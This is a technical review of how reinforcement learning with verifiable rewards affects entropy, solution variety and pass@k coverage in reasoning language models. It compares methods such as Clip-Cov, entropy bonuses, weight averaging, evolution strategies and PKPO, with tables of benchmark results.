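| | 7B, average | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 | 21.8 | 84.2 |
| Clip-higher | 39.8 | 46.5 | 35.6 | 77.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 | 32.3 | 87.0 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 84.6 |

Both new methods beat clip-higher on average, with larger gains for the larger model. KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did. But the benchmark scores measure accuracy, and on four of the seven benchmarks the model gave a single answer by always choosing the most likely token. The scores therefore don't show whether the models kept more of their correct solutions.

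The methods don't prevent every kind of failure either. *What Broke & Why* recommends Clip-Cov over a general entropy bonus or a looser clip, but reports a run in which Clip-Cov improved results early and the model's responses later became drastically shorter. In another run, without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy fluctuated.

### Entropy bonuses

The traditional way to keep entropy from falling in reinforcement learning is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy, times a coefficient, to the objective. The coefficient is hard to choose. Cui and colleagues found that 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect and that 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy stable but gave no better accuracy than the alternatives. A KL penalty against the base model also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

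*Scaling Up RL* describes a more flexible entropy bonus that switches on or off to hold entropy near a target. This slowed the fall in entropy, as did clip-higher. But someone still has to choose the target, and Cui and colleagues leave open whether there is a best level of entropy.

A general entropy bonus rewards uncertainty everywhere, including in the middle of a calculation where only one token is right. Cheng and colleagues found that uncertainty in Qwen2.5-7B was concentrated in more useful places. Entropy was higher at words that guide the argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", in sentences where the model checked its own work, and in sentences unlike those the base model tended to write.

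One method raises each token's advantage by an amount that grows with the token's entropy, up to half the size of the original advantage. For example, an advantage of 1.73 in a correct rollout can rise to 2.60 for the most uncertain tokens, and an advantage of −0.58 in a wrong rollout can rise to −0.29, which halves the penalty. Training treats the added amount as a constant, so the model can't increase its reward simply by becoming less certain.

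The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, with pass@1 and then pass@256 in per cent.

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.2 / 66.7 | 2.2 / 50.0 |
| GRPO | 11.9 / 46.7 | 10.7 / 50.0 |
| GRPO with an ordinary entropy bonus | 16.0 / 50.0 | 9.3 / 50.0 |
| GRPO with the entropy term in the advantage | 12.6 / 56.7 | 11.8 / 53.3 |

The new method had better coverage than GRPO on both exams, by three problems on one and one problem on the other, but on AIME 2024 it recovered only half of the coverage GRPO had lost. The ordinary bonus did better than its reputation suggests and had the highest pass@1 on AIME 2024, but it made entropy spike after about 1,500 steps.

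The run with better coverage also had lower entropy, which suggests that entropy does not reliably measure exploration. By step 2,000, entropy was 0.17 with the new method and 0.34 with GRPO alone. This is consistent with the covariance rule, because strongly reinforcing a token where the model is uncertain makes it more confident there and lowers its entropy. The responses also became longer, which may explain some of the improvement, since the model had more room to try a second approach within a single attempt.

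### Uncertain tokens and fewer answers

Wu and colleagues compared token entropy with *answer entropy*, which applies the same formula to the final answers in 32 attempts at a problem. DAPO-32B was not the only model in which the two moved apart:

| Starting model and trained model | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
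| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

Answer entropy fell in every pair, whether token entropy rose or fell. Skywork-OR1-7B had lower token entropy than AceReason-7B but slightly higher answer entropy, even though both started from the same model.

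DAPO-32B is the most extreme case, because its solutions also became much longer. Multiplying average token entropy by average length gives a rough measure of the uncertainty in a whole solution. For DAPO-32B, this measure rose from about 260 to about 1,450 while answer entropy fell by more than half, so the trained model could write a far greater variety of texts but reached fewer different answers.

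Higher accuracy explains only part of the fall in answer entropy. On Minerva, DAPO training raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, from 24.6% to 32.5%, while answer entropy dropped from 2.27 to 0.96. If the model had gone from 32 different wrong answers to the right answer every time on 8% of the problems, average answer entropy would have fallen by only 0.28. Most of the drop must therefore have come from the model repeating the same wrong answers more often.

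Repeating a wrong answer can lower coverage, because it uses an attempt that could have gone to something else. But answer entropy can't detect the loss of a correct method, because a maths problem usually has one correct answer, and different ways of reaching it count as the same outcome.

These results help explain why raising the temperature until a trained model's entropy matched the base model's recovered so little of the lost coverage.

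### Runs that collapse as entropy rises

Too much entropy can also ruin a run. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the reward collapsed, falling by more than half within 50 steps and staying down. This differs from exploration collapse, which needn't lower the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B on maths problems and on questions about tables and text. In all four combinations of model and dataset, the reward collapsed as entropy rose sharply.

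To test whether the rise in entropy contributed to the collapse, they estimated how much each token's update would change entropy and used the estimates to filter updates. Removing the updates that would raise entropy most kept all four runs stable. When they also removed those that would lower it most, the runs collapsed sooner than with no filter. For example, Gemma3-4B on MATH problems collapsed after 500 to 600 steps without a filter and after about 250 with both kinds removed.

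This is much better evidence than a correlation. If smaller or fewer updates were enough to stabilise training, removing both kinds should have helped too. But YSS and colleagues deliberately chose settings prone to collapse, including four updates on each batch of rollouts, so the later updates rely on slightly outdated samples. The results therefore don't show that rising entropy is harmful in a stable run. They also include no measure of coverage, and the filter removes some of the same updates that clip-higher was designed to let through.

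Entropy can also fall while a model is really improving. *Exploration vs Exploitation* links gains from spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether the answer is right, to clipping that lowers entropy. But lowering entropy was not enough on its own to produce the gains. High or low entropy doesn't by itself show that training is going well.

### Counting only correct solutions

Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, argue that ordinary entropy gives the wrong incentive because there are far more ways to be wrong than right. A model can raise its entropy simply by making more varied mistakes. They propose *effective entropy*, which leaves out every wrong solution:

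H_eff = −Σ r(y) × π(y) × log π(y)

The sum runs over complete solutions y, and r(y) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. Their training method, VEPO, adds this quantity to the GRPO objective. Correct solutions get an extra push, larger for less probable ones, and wrong solutions get none.

The three-answer model shows how this measure behaves:

| A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | Effective entropy |
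|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.74 |

Among the fully correct policies, the even split scores highest and the policy that always gives A scores zero, as it should. But the starting policy, which is right only 40% of the time, scores higher than a policy that is always right but splits 3 to 1. The highest-scoring policy overall is wrong about a quarter of the time. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure mixes the probability of being correct with the variety of correct solutions.

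They argue that the odd behaviour at high probabilities doesn't matter in practice. It arises only when a solution has a probability above 1/e (about 0.37), and any single solution of realistic length is far less likely than that.

Length causes a different problem. The extra push is −(1 + log π(y)), and the log-probability of a solution is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A 1,000-token solution whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a log-probability of −223, so its push is 222. If an equally long solution has equally predictable wording but uses a method that is three times rarer, its log-probability is only 1.1 lower and its push is half a per cent larger. A 2,000-token solution by the common method would get twice the push. VEPO therefore rewards length and unusual wording far more than it rewards a rare method.

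Fu and colleagues trained distilled models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on six maths benchmarks. VEPO raised average accuracy above GRPO's at both sizes. Its pass@32 results were mixed on individual benchmarks, though with the 1.5B model it had the highest average of the methods compared.

They also measured variety directly. On MATH500 problems that all the compared models had solved, they took the same number of correct solutions from each model and counted the distinct strategies. Otherwise, a more accurate model could have shown more strategies just because it had more correct solutions. VEPO produced the most strategies. The weakness in the formula makes it unclear why, but a count of strategies is better evidence of varied reasoning than any of the entropy figures.

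## A number puzzle whose correct solutions can all be listed

Counting the strategies in a model's samples misses correct strategies that the model never tries. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided this problem by using Countdown, a number puzzle for which a program can list every correct solution.

A Countdown puzzle gives three or four numbers and a target. The solver has to reach the target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. One of Zhou and Li's examples has the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24. Its solutions include:

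- 4 × 7 + 5 − 9
- 4 × 9 − 5 − 7
- (9 − 5) × 7 − 4

Expressions that differ only in the order or grouping of a sum or product count as one solution. *Solution coverage* is the share of a puzzle's solutions that a model finds in a fixed number of attempts. On a puzzle with eight solutions, a model that writes the same correct one 320 times has a solution coverage of 12.5%.

Zhou and Li also group solutions by their opening, meaning the first number and operation. The first two solutions above open with "4 ×" and the third opens with "9 −". Their 150 test puzzles had about 2.5 possible openings on average.

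### Fewer solutions to the same puzzles

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and no KL penalty, and sampled 320 solutions per puzzle at several points in the run. They also tested published checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For this test they used 135 puzzles that were not in that model's training data.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
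|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

In the PPO run, coverage more than tripled by step 50 and then fell by two-thirds. Fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format, so much of the early rise probably came from learning the format. Zhou and Li therefore measure the fall from step 50. This is reasonable, but the run still ended with slightly higher measured coverage than the base model. They also write that pass@1 rose more than fiftyfold after step 50, but their own figures show an increase of about 5.6 times.

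The clearest evidence comes from 58 puzzles that the PPO model solved at both step 50 and step 275. Between those steps, solution coverage fell from 56.4% to 28.6%. Pass@k did not show this loss, since pass@1 rose from 11.7% to 73.7% and pass@64 from 96.0% to 97.1%. At step 275, the model wrote about 236 correct solutions per puzzle, up from 37 at step 50, but they covered only half as much of the list.

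The model solved another 33 puzzles at step 50 but not at step 275, and there were no puzzles it solved only at step 275. The later model failed all 33 even with 2,048 attempts at each, but it also never gave a validly formatted answer to any of them. The test cut solutions off at 256 tokens, although training had allowed 1,024, so the model may have run out of tokens. The shorter limit can't explain the whole result, because coverage still fell by 43% in the GRPO test, which allowed 1,024 tokens.

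### The change before the first arithmetic step

To find where in a solution the change occurred, Zhou and Li measured the probability the PPO model gave each token in 1,530 correct solutions written by the solver program, at steps 25 and 275. For tokens before the first operation sign, the average log-probability fell by 4.50, which corresponds to dividing the probability by about 90. For tokens after the sign, it fell by only 0.28, which corresponds to dividing the probability by 1.3. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71.

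The change per token was therefore 16 times as large in the opening as in the rest of the solution under PPO, and 11 times as large under GRPO. Although the opening is only a few tokens long, it accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in a whole solution's log-probability in the PPO run, which was 8.5 in the opening and 3.1 in the rest.

Some of that may be unrelated to the choice of opening. The largest fall came on a token that Zhou and Li identify as the first number. At step 25 the model already gave this token a typical probability of about 1 in 5,000, which is very low for a choice between three or four numbers. The model may have given most of the probability to a different layout at that point.

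Openings narrow partly because a likelier opening gets larger updates, as with the two correct answers in the three-answer model. Openings also differ in how often the model completes them successfully. Suppose two openings are equally likely, and the model succeeds 60% of the time after one and 40% after the other. Training lowers the probability of the second because its success rate is below average, even though it can lead to a correct solution and the model might have become better at it with practice.

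### Completing an unused opening

If the model has stopped choosing an opening but can still complete it, supplying the opening should help. Zhou and Li gave the model a start such as "Let me try: 4 *". At step 275 of the PPO run, this raised the chance of a correct solution with that opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. Choosing the remaining arithmetic at random would succeed about 7% of the time. At step 50, the model completed the supplied openings correctly 11.3% of the time, so training had improved this ability.

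When given the chosen opening, the GRPO model also completed it more often, 18.8% of the time instead of 10.4%. But as variety increased, its chance of solving the puzzle by any route fell from 43.4% to 35.4%.

The most direct test of lost ability used 28 openings that the PPO model had chosen at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never chose in 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the later model completed them 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the earlier one. The difference is within sampling error, and there is no sign that the later model had lost the ability to complete these openings, even though it had stopped choosing them.

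This doesn't hold for every unused opening. In a larger set of puzzles, the later model completed only 8.7% of 276 supplied openings that it never chose. The model may never have been good at these, so the low figure doesn't show that training destroyed an ability.

Supplying openings also helped on the 33 lost puzzles. When Zhou and Li added a workable opening to the model's failed attempts and let it continue, it reached a correct solution 22.7% of the time. Letting it continue without an opening worked 11.7% of the time, even though none of the 2,048 ordinary attempts had succeeded. Problems that look permanently lost in a pass@k test may therefore still be within a model's ability, and some may only require letting the model continue for longer.

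### How far this extends to maths benchmarks

Nobody can list every correct solution to an ordinary maths problem, so Zhou and Li used the first calculation in a solution as a substitute for its opening. They compared the 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 base models with their SimpleRLZoo versions on six benchmarks. For the 7B model, training raised pass@1 from 37.9% to 51.0% and left pass@64 at about 76%. The entropy of the first calculation fell from 1.06 to 0.74. Among correct solutions to GSM8K problems, it fell from 0.89 to 0.29, so correct solutions also became less varied. The 14B model showed the same pattern.

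One GSM8K problem asks how many cookies someone baked last year, given what happened to this year's batch. The 7B base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct solutions. The trained model never worked backwards in 64 attempts, and 53 of its solutions set up the same equation.

The evidence that the change is concentrated at the start is weaker here. When the base and trained models scored the same solutions, the extra shift before the first calculation was only 0.19 to 0.34 per token, depending on the benchmark. It was also spread over a broad early stretch of text, with no sharp jump at one decision.

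Zhou and Li also gave the trained model first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model had not in 64 attempts. The trained model then solved the problem 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500. This test is less demanding than the one in Countdown, because the model can abandon the supplied calculation and still reach the right answer by its usual method. The results support the idea that RLVR narrows how solutions begin, but they can't show how many complete methods the model has kept.

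Not every training recipe narrows the choice of first calculation this much. OLMo-3 7B, an open model, went through supervised training, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally RLVR. The RLVR stage raised its pass@1 from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.27 to 1.14.

Supervised training on several solutions per Countdown puzzle gave even higher coverage. Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on up to four solver-written solutions for each puzzle. Its solution coverage was 70.9%, against 26.8% for the GRPO model, but its pass@1 was lower, at 33.3% against 42.9%. Training on only one solution per puzzle gave 47.1% coverage. The comparison favours supervised training because the solver supplies solutions that GRPO would have to discover. When they trained the four-solution model further with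 GRPO, its token entropy fell to 0.085. This suggests that its range of solutions could narrow again, though they give no coverage figure for that run.

### Strategy collapse and a late fall in accuracy

In Countdown, the PPO model kept most of its accuracy as its solutions became less varied. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue that such narrowing can eventually destroy accuracy. They trained Qwen and Phi models with five methods: GRPO, two variants of it, and two versions that each add a different penalty for moving away from a reference model. With all five, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose at first and later fell abruptly.

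They group solutions into strategies by how training on one solution affects the others. For each solution, they take the gradient of its log-probability, which gives the direction in parameter space that makes the solution more likely. If the gradients of two solutions point in similar directions, reinforcing one also reinforces the other. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other and updates on every other solution affect both in nearly the same way.

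This definition needs no human judgement about methods, but the number of strategies depends on how similar the reactions have to be. To check whether the groups correspond to methods, Huang and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, label the methods in correct MATH500 solutions. Solutions using the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions using different methods. To estimate how many strategies are available, they had DeepSeek-V4-Pro list methods for 1,000 MATH problems and took the smallest number it gave for any problem, which was four. This estimate is much less certain than Countdown's complete list.

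Full gradients are too large to compare throughout training, so their warning index uses gradients with respect to the logits. If v_i is this gradient for rollout i, the index is

MEI = ‖Σ v_i‖² / Σ ‖v_i‖²

The Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI) equals 1 when the rollouts' gradients are unrelated and 16 when 16 rollouts have identical gradients. The alarm level is 1.013, three standard deviations above normal for models that have not yet had RLVR. With 16 gradients of equal length, this corresponds to an average cosine similarity of less than 0.001. The alarm therefore detects very slight alignment, long before all the rollouts use one strategy. In Huang and colleagues' example GRPO run, the index crossed the alarm level early in training and surged just before accuracy collapsed. The surge may be more useful than the alarm for deciding when to stop.

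The proposed explanation of the collapse combines two theorems: RLVR concentrates probability on a single strategy per problem, and a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to be accurate. But the second theorem counts strategies separately for each problem, so a model with one strategy for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026 has 30. The minimum is only about nine at the 43.3% accuracy that Qwen3-4B reached with GRPO. One reliable strategy per problem would be enough, so the theorems don't imply that accuracy must fall.

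One of Huang and colleagues' examples points to another cause. On a physics question, a collapsed model reached the right answer several times but kept reopening the calculation and never stopped. Such a model would lose accuracy even if it had kept several good methods. Huang and colleagues also found that GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, did not follow the pattern. They attribute this to the small number of possible answers, which breaks an assumption of their second theorem.

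The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, provides better evidence that strategies matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests four methods for each training problem, and a penalty keeps correct solutions for one method from gaining probability much faster than those for the others. Qwen3-4B trained with Mesh Learning scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% with GRPO, and avoided the late collapse. Giving GRPO the suggestions without the penalty left accuracy at 43.3%. Balancing the methods therefore seems to help, although the penalty may also stabilise training in other ways.

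### Averaging weights with an earlier checkpoint

If an earlier checkpoint has more variety and a later one more accuracy, averaging their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may combine the two. Dang and colleagues did this mainly with models that had received supervised training on written solutions. They averaged the latest weights with those from early in the same training:

averaged weights = ½ × early weights + ½ × late weights

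Averaging the two models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original. As supervised training of Gemma-2-2B on maths continued, its pass@1 rose, but its pass@k at larger k soon began to fall. Averaging recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1. On MATH500, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better when a majority vote or a reward model chose among its answers.

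Their explanation is that pass@k depends on both average accuracy and how success is spread across problems. A higher temperature made success rates more even but lowered their average, while weight averaging improved both. The averaged model was also a better starting point for GRPO, reaching a higher pass@1 with less data than either the last checkpoint or an early one.

Zhou and Li applied the idea after RLVR, averaging only layers 20 to 28 of the PPO model at step 275 with the same layers at step 50. They compared this with simpler ways to restore variety, using 64 samples on each of 100 puzzles:

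| | Pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Step 275, unchanged | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompt asking for a different method | 28.2% | 12.5% |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4% | 12.7% |
| Late layers averaged with step 50 | 30.5% | 15.2% |
| Half the samples from step 50, half from step 275 | 16.1% | 21.1% |

Averaging the late layers raised coverage by a relative 37% with no clear change in pass@1, but most of the variety present at step 50 was still missing. Splitting the samples between the two checkpoints recovered more of it but lowered average accuracy substantially, which may be acceptable to someone who can check every answer.

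Zhou and Li argue that weight averaging works by bringing back openings the model had stopped using. But weight averaging changes the whole solution, so a different test gives better evidence that openings matter. Spreading attempts evenly over the openings that the solver identified as workable raised coverage by 7.7 points at step 275 but made no difference at step 50, when the model still used a range of openings. This method requires a solver, so it can't be used on most problems.

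### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies train the weights without using gradients of individual solutions. Each update starts with N copies of the model, each with different random noise ε_i added to its weights. Every copy attempts the training problems and gets an overall score. The algorithm standardises the scores, much as GRPO standardises rewards within a group, and then moves the original weights towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt:

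new weights = old weights + α × (1/N) × Σ z_i ε_i

Here z_i is the standardised score and α sets the size of the step. Around 30 copies have been enough for language models, although researchers had long assumed that the method required thousands. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) compared the method with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and two later papers examined the method's effect on pass@k.

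Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared evolution strategies with GRPO using the same amount of computation. They trained the first three models in the table below on GSM8K and tested them on six benchmarks. They trained the last model on harder maths problems and tested it on four maths benchmarks. Each cell gives the average pass@1 followed by pass@32, in per cent.

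| | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

Evolution strategies had the highest pass@32 every time, but GRPO always had the higher pass@1, and evolution strategies slightly lowered pass@1 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some of their advantage in pass@32 may come from training the model less far towards high accuracy. That can't fully explain the result for the Llama model, because its pass@32 rose above its starting level.

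In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, evolution strategies typically matched reinforcement learning at two attempts and scored higher with more. With enough attempts, the base model overtook the Qwen2.5-Instruct models trained with reinforcement learning, but not those trained with evolution strategies. For the largest models, Hayes and colleagues compared their own runs with published reinforcement learning checkpoints, so differences in training set-up may explain part of the gap.

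It is less clear why evolution strategies preserve coverage. Hayes and colleagues argue that the noise favours weights that still work after small changes, and that such weights support a broader range of solutions. But a model that is almost certain of one correct answer can also still work after small changes to its weights. With very little noise, the average update follows the ordinary gradient of the average reward, which favours the likelier of two correct answers.

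Ba and colleagues argue that variation among the copies raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If one copy solves a problem 10% of the time and another 50%, one attempt from each gives a 55% chance of at least one success. Two attempts from a single model that solves it 30% of the time, the same average, give a 51% chance. However, training ends with one model, and their proof that this model keeps the advantage requires its success rates to stay close to those of a mixture that favours the better copies.

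Evolution strategies moved the weights more than 40 times as far from their starting point as GRPO did, so smaller weight changes are not the explanation, although undoing most of the smallest changes barely affected accuracy on the target tasks. Ba and colleagues also tried evolution strategies followed by GRPO. On the distilled model, this gave a pass@1 of 52.3% and a pass@32 of 79.2%, nearly matching the accuracy of GRPO alone with better coverage. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same sequence lowered pass@32 to 76.5%, below the result for GRPO alone.

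## Training for at least one success in k attempts

Ordinary RLVR maximises the chance that one attempt succeeds. When someone can check k attempts, it seems natural to train instead for pass@k, the chance that at least one of them succeeds. Several methods do this, and they differ from ordinary RLVR mainly in how much weight they give each problem.

### The gradient for a single problem

The slope of pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), the same quantity that Bayesian Boundary Gating uses to choose problems. Training changes p through the model's parameters, so the chain rule gives

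gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) × gradient of p

Ordinary RLVR follows the gradient of p, and the new objective only multiplies that gradient by a weight proportional to (1 − p)^(k−1). Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) point out in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* that this factor is the chance that k − 1 other attempts all fail. A success changes the outcome only in that case.

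With k = 8, the weight is 7.46 when p is 0.01 and 0.0625 when p is 0.5. A problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts therefore gets about 119 times the weight of one it solves half the time. The weight falls to 1 when p is about 0.26, and problems with a higher p count for less than in ordinary training.

The weight is the same for every correct solution to a problem, so the objective still doesn't favor any of them. In the three-answer model, where A and B are correct and A starts three times as likely as B, pass@8 multiplies all three logit changes by the same number. With small steps and exact gradients, the policy passes through the same points as before, and A is 4.6 times as likely as B when p reaches 70%. But the weight has fallen to 0.0017 by then, so training on this problem almost stops. This may preserve B in practice, much as skipping well-solved problems protected coverage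 in the overtraining experiments.

Pass@k can reward variety when a model can't identify which method a problem needs. Suppose algebra always solves 60% of problems, diagrams always solve the other 40%, and each fails on the problems the other solves. Suppose also that the model chooses algebra with the same probability on every problem. Always using algebra gives a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 60%. Using each method half the time gives a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%. Ordinary training therefore favours the first policy, and pass@8 training favours the second. Pass@8 training favours mixing here because the score is averaged over problems that need different methods, and it doesn't help preserve two methods that both work on the same problem.

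### How PKPO estimates the gradient

Nobody knows p during training, so the algorithm has to estimate the gradient from rollouts. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a method called PKPO that works for any k up to the number of rollouts n:

1. Sample n rollouts and consider every possible set of k of them.
2. Give each set a reward of 1 if it contains a correct rollout and 0 if it doesn't.
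3. Credit every rollout in a set with the set's reward.
4. Average each rollout's credit over all the sets, counting 0 for sets that don't include it.

A rollout belongs to a share k/n of the sets. If it is correct, all of those sets succeed, so its reward is k/n. If it is wrong, a set succeeds only when one of the other k − 1 members is correct, so its reward is

(k/n) × [1 − C(n − 1 − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)]

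where c is the number of correct rollouts. The part in square brackets is the pass@k estimator from the Codex paper, applied to the other n − 1 rollouts with k − 1 attempts. With eight rollouts and k = 4, the rewards are:

| Correct rollouts | Reward of each correct one | Reward of each wrong one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.214 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.357 | 0.143 |
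| 4 | 0.500 | 0.486 | 0.014 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

Every rollout, right or wrong, gets credit for the sets in which some other member is correct. Walder and Karkhanis say that rewarding wrong rollouts encourages exploration. This credit doesn't depend on the rollout itself, so its effect on the gradient averages out to zero, and it doesn't make wrong answers more likely on average. The expected gradient comes only from the extra credit a correct rollout gets when all the others in its set are wrong, which produces the weight k(1 − p)^(k−1) in the estimate.

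The shared credit does add noise. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, call it "hitchhiking" and remove it. Walder and Karkhanis also subtract it in the version they use for their experiments. With rewards of 1 and 0, both methods then give wrong rollouts nothing and each correct rollout

(k/n) × C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)

With eight rollouts and k = 4, this is 0.50 for a single correct rollout, 0.29 for each of two correct rollouts, and zero for each when six or more are correct.

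PKPO also handles graded rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes. The reward for a set of attempts is then the highest reward in the set, and the objective is called max@k.

### What PKPO changed in practice

Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma2 and Llama3.1 models with 16 rollouts per problem, repeating each run three times. The tasks were MATH problems, Python programming and the easier public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, which require inferring the rule behind a few example grids. Each cell shows pass@1 followed by pass@16 on held-out problems, in per cent.

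| | Ordinary objective (k = 1) | PKPO with k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 / 56.8 | 48.6 / 61.9 |
| Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B, programming | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.6 / 79.3 |
| Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 / 8.2 | 26.7 / 44.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 / 8.0 | 29.7 / 43.1 |

On maths and programming, PKPO raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points and lowered pass@1 by about 2 to 4. Each extra attempt should add less to the score than the one before, but with the ordinary objective, Llama's programming score rises by 0.07 points from one attempt to two and by 1.77 from two to four. The scores for different numbers of attempts therefore probably come from separate samples or settings.

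On ARC-AGI-1, PKPO improved pass@1 as well. The share of training puzzles solved at least once by the end of the run is a direct measure of historical exploration. For Gemma2-9B, it was 12% with the ordinary objective, 25% with an entropy bonus and 84% with PKPO. It was only 22% when k was set to 16, the full number of rollouts, probably because there is then only one possible set of rollouts and the estimate is very noisy.

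Walder and Karkhanis think PKPO helps here by improving exploration. Judging from the weights, this could happen because PKPO nearly stops training on puzzles once the model solves them reliably, so they have less chance to narrow the policy before it solves others. But the comparison probably overstates PKPO's advantage over GRPO, because the ordinary runs subtracted the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which already gives rare successes extra weight.

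The loss in pass@1 also seems avoidable. In another run, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and beat it at every larger number of attempts they tested.

### Pass@k Training

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, reached a similar method by modifying GRPO's advantages. They began by dividing the rollouts into separate groups of k and rewarding each group for its best member. This needs many rollouts, so they next drew overlapping groups at random from the same rollouts, and finally worked out the average over all possible groups. If R is the share of groups that contain a correct rollout, a correct rollout's advantage is

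A = √((1 − R) / R)

With eight rollouts, two of them correct, and k = 4, R is 0.786. The advantage is 0.52 for each correct rollout and −0.17 for each wrong one, which is 0.30 times the GRPO values of 1.73 and −0.58. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, in general, the method multiplies all of a problem's GRPO advantages by one factor, which depends on how many rollouts were correct.

Chen and colleagues measure the effort spent on a problem by summing the absolute values of its advantages. In GRPO, this total is largest for problems with 50% accuracy. When training for at least one success in k attempts, they put the peak at 25%, which matches their formula for k = 4 with 32 rollouts. For k = 8, the formula gives 12.5%.

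They also tested whether rewarding wrong rollouts helps by itself. In ordinary training, they rewarded a random 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong rollouts. Both pass@1 and pass@k got worse, and more so at the higher percentages. This supports the idea that the benefit comes from reweighting problems.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Instruct models on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@k, in per cent.

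| | Before training | Ordinary training | Pass@k Training | Pass@k Training, then ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| 32B | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |

Two-stage training improved the 7B model a lot but the 32B model very little. Much of the difference comes from code-breaking puzzles. The 7B model scored 1.2% on these after ordinary training and 96.9% after both stages, while the 32B model reached 95.8% with ordinary training alone. As with ARC-AGI-1, the pass@k objective seems to help most when ordinary training gets stuck. The second stage also adds training steps, which could explain some of the gain.

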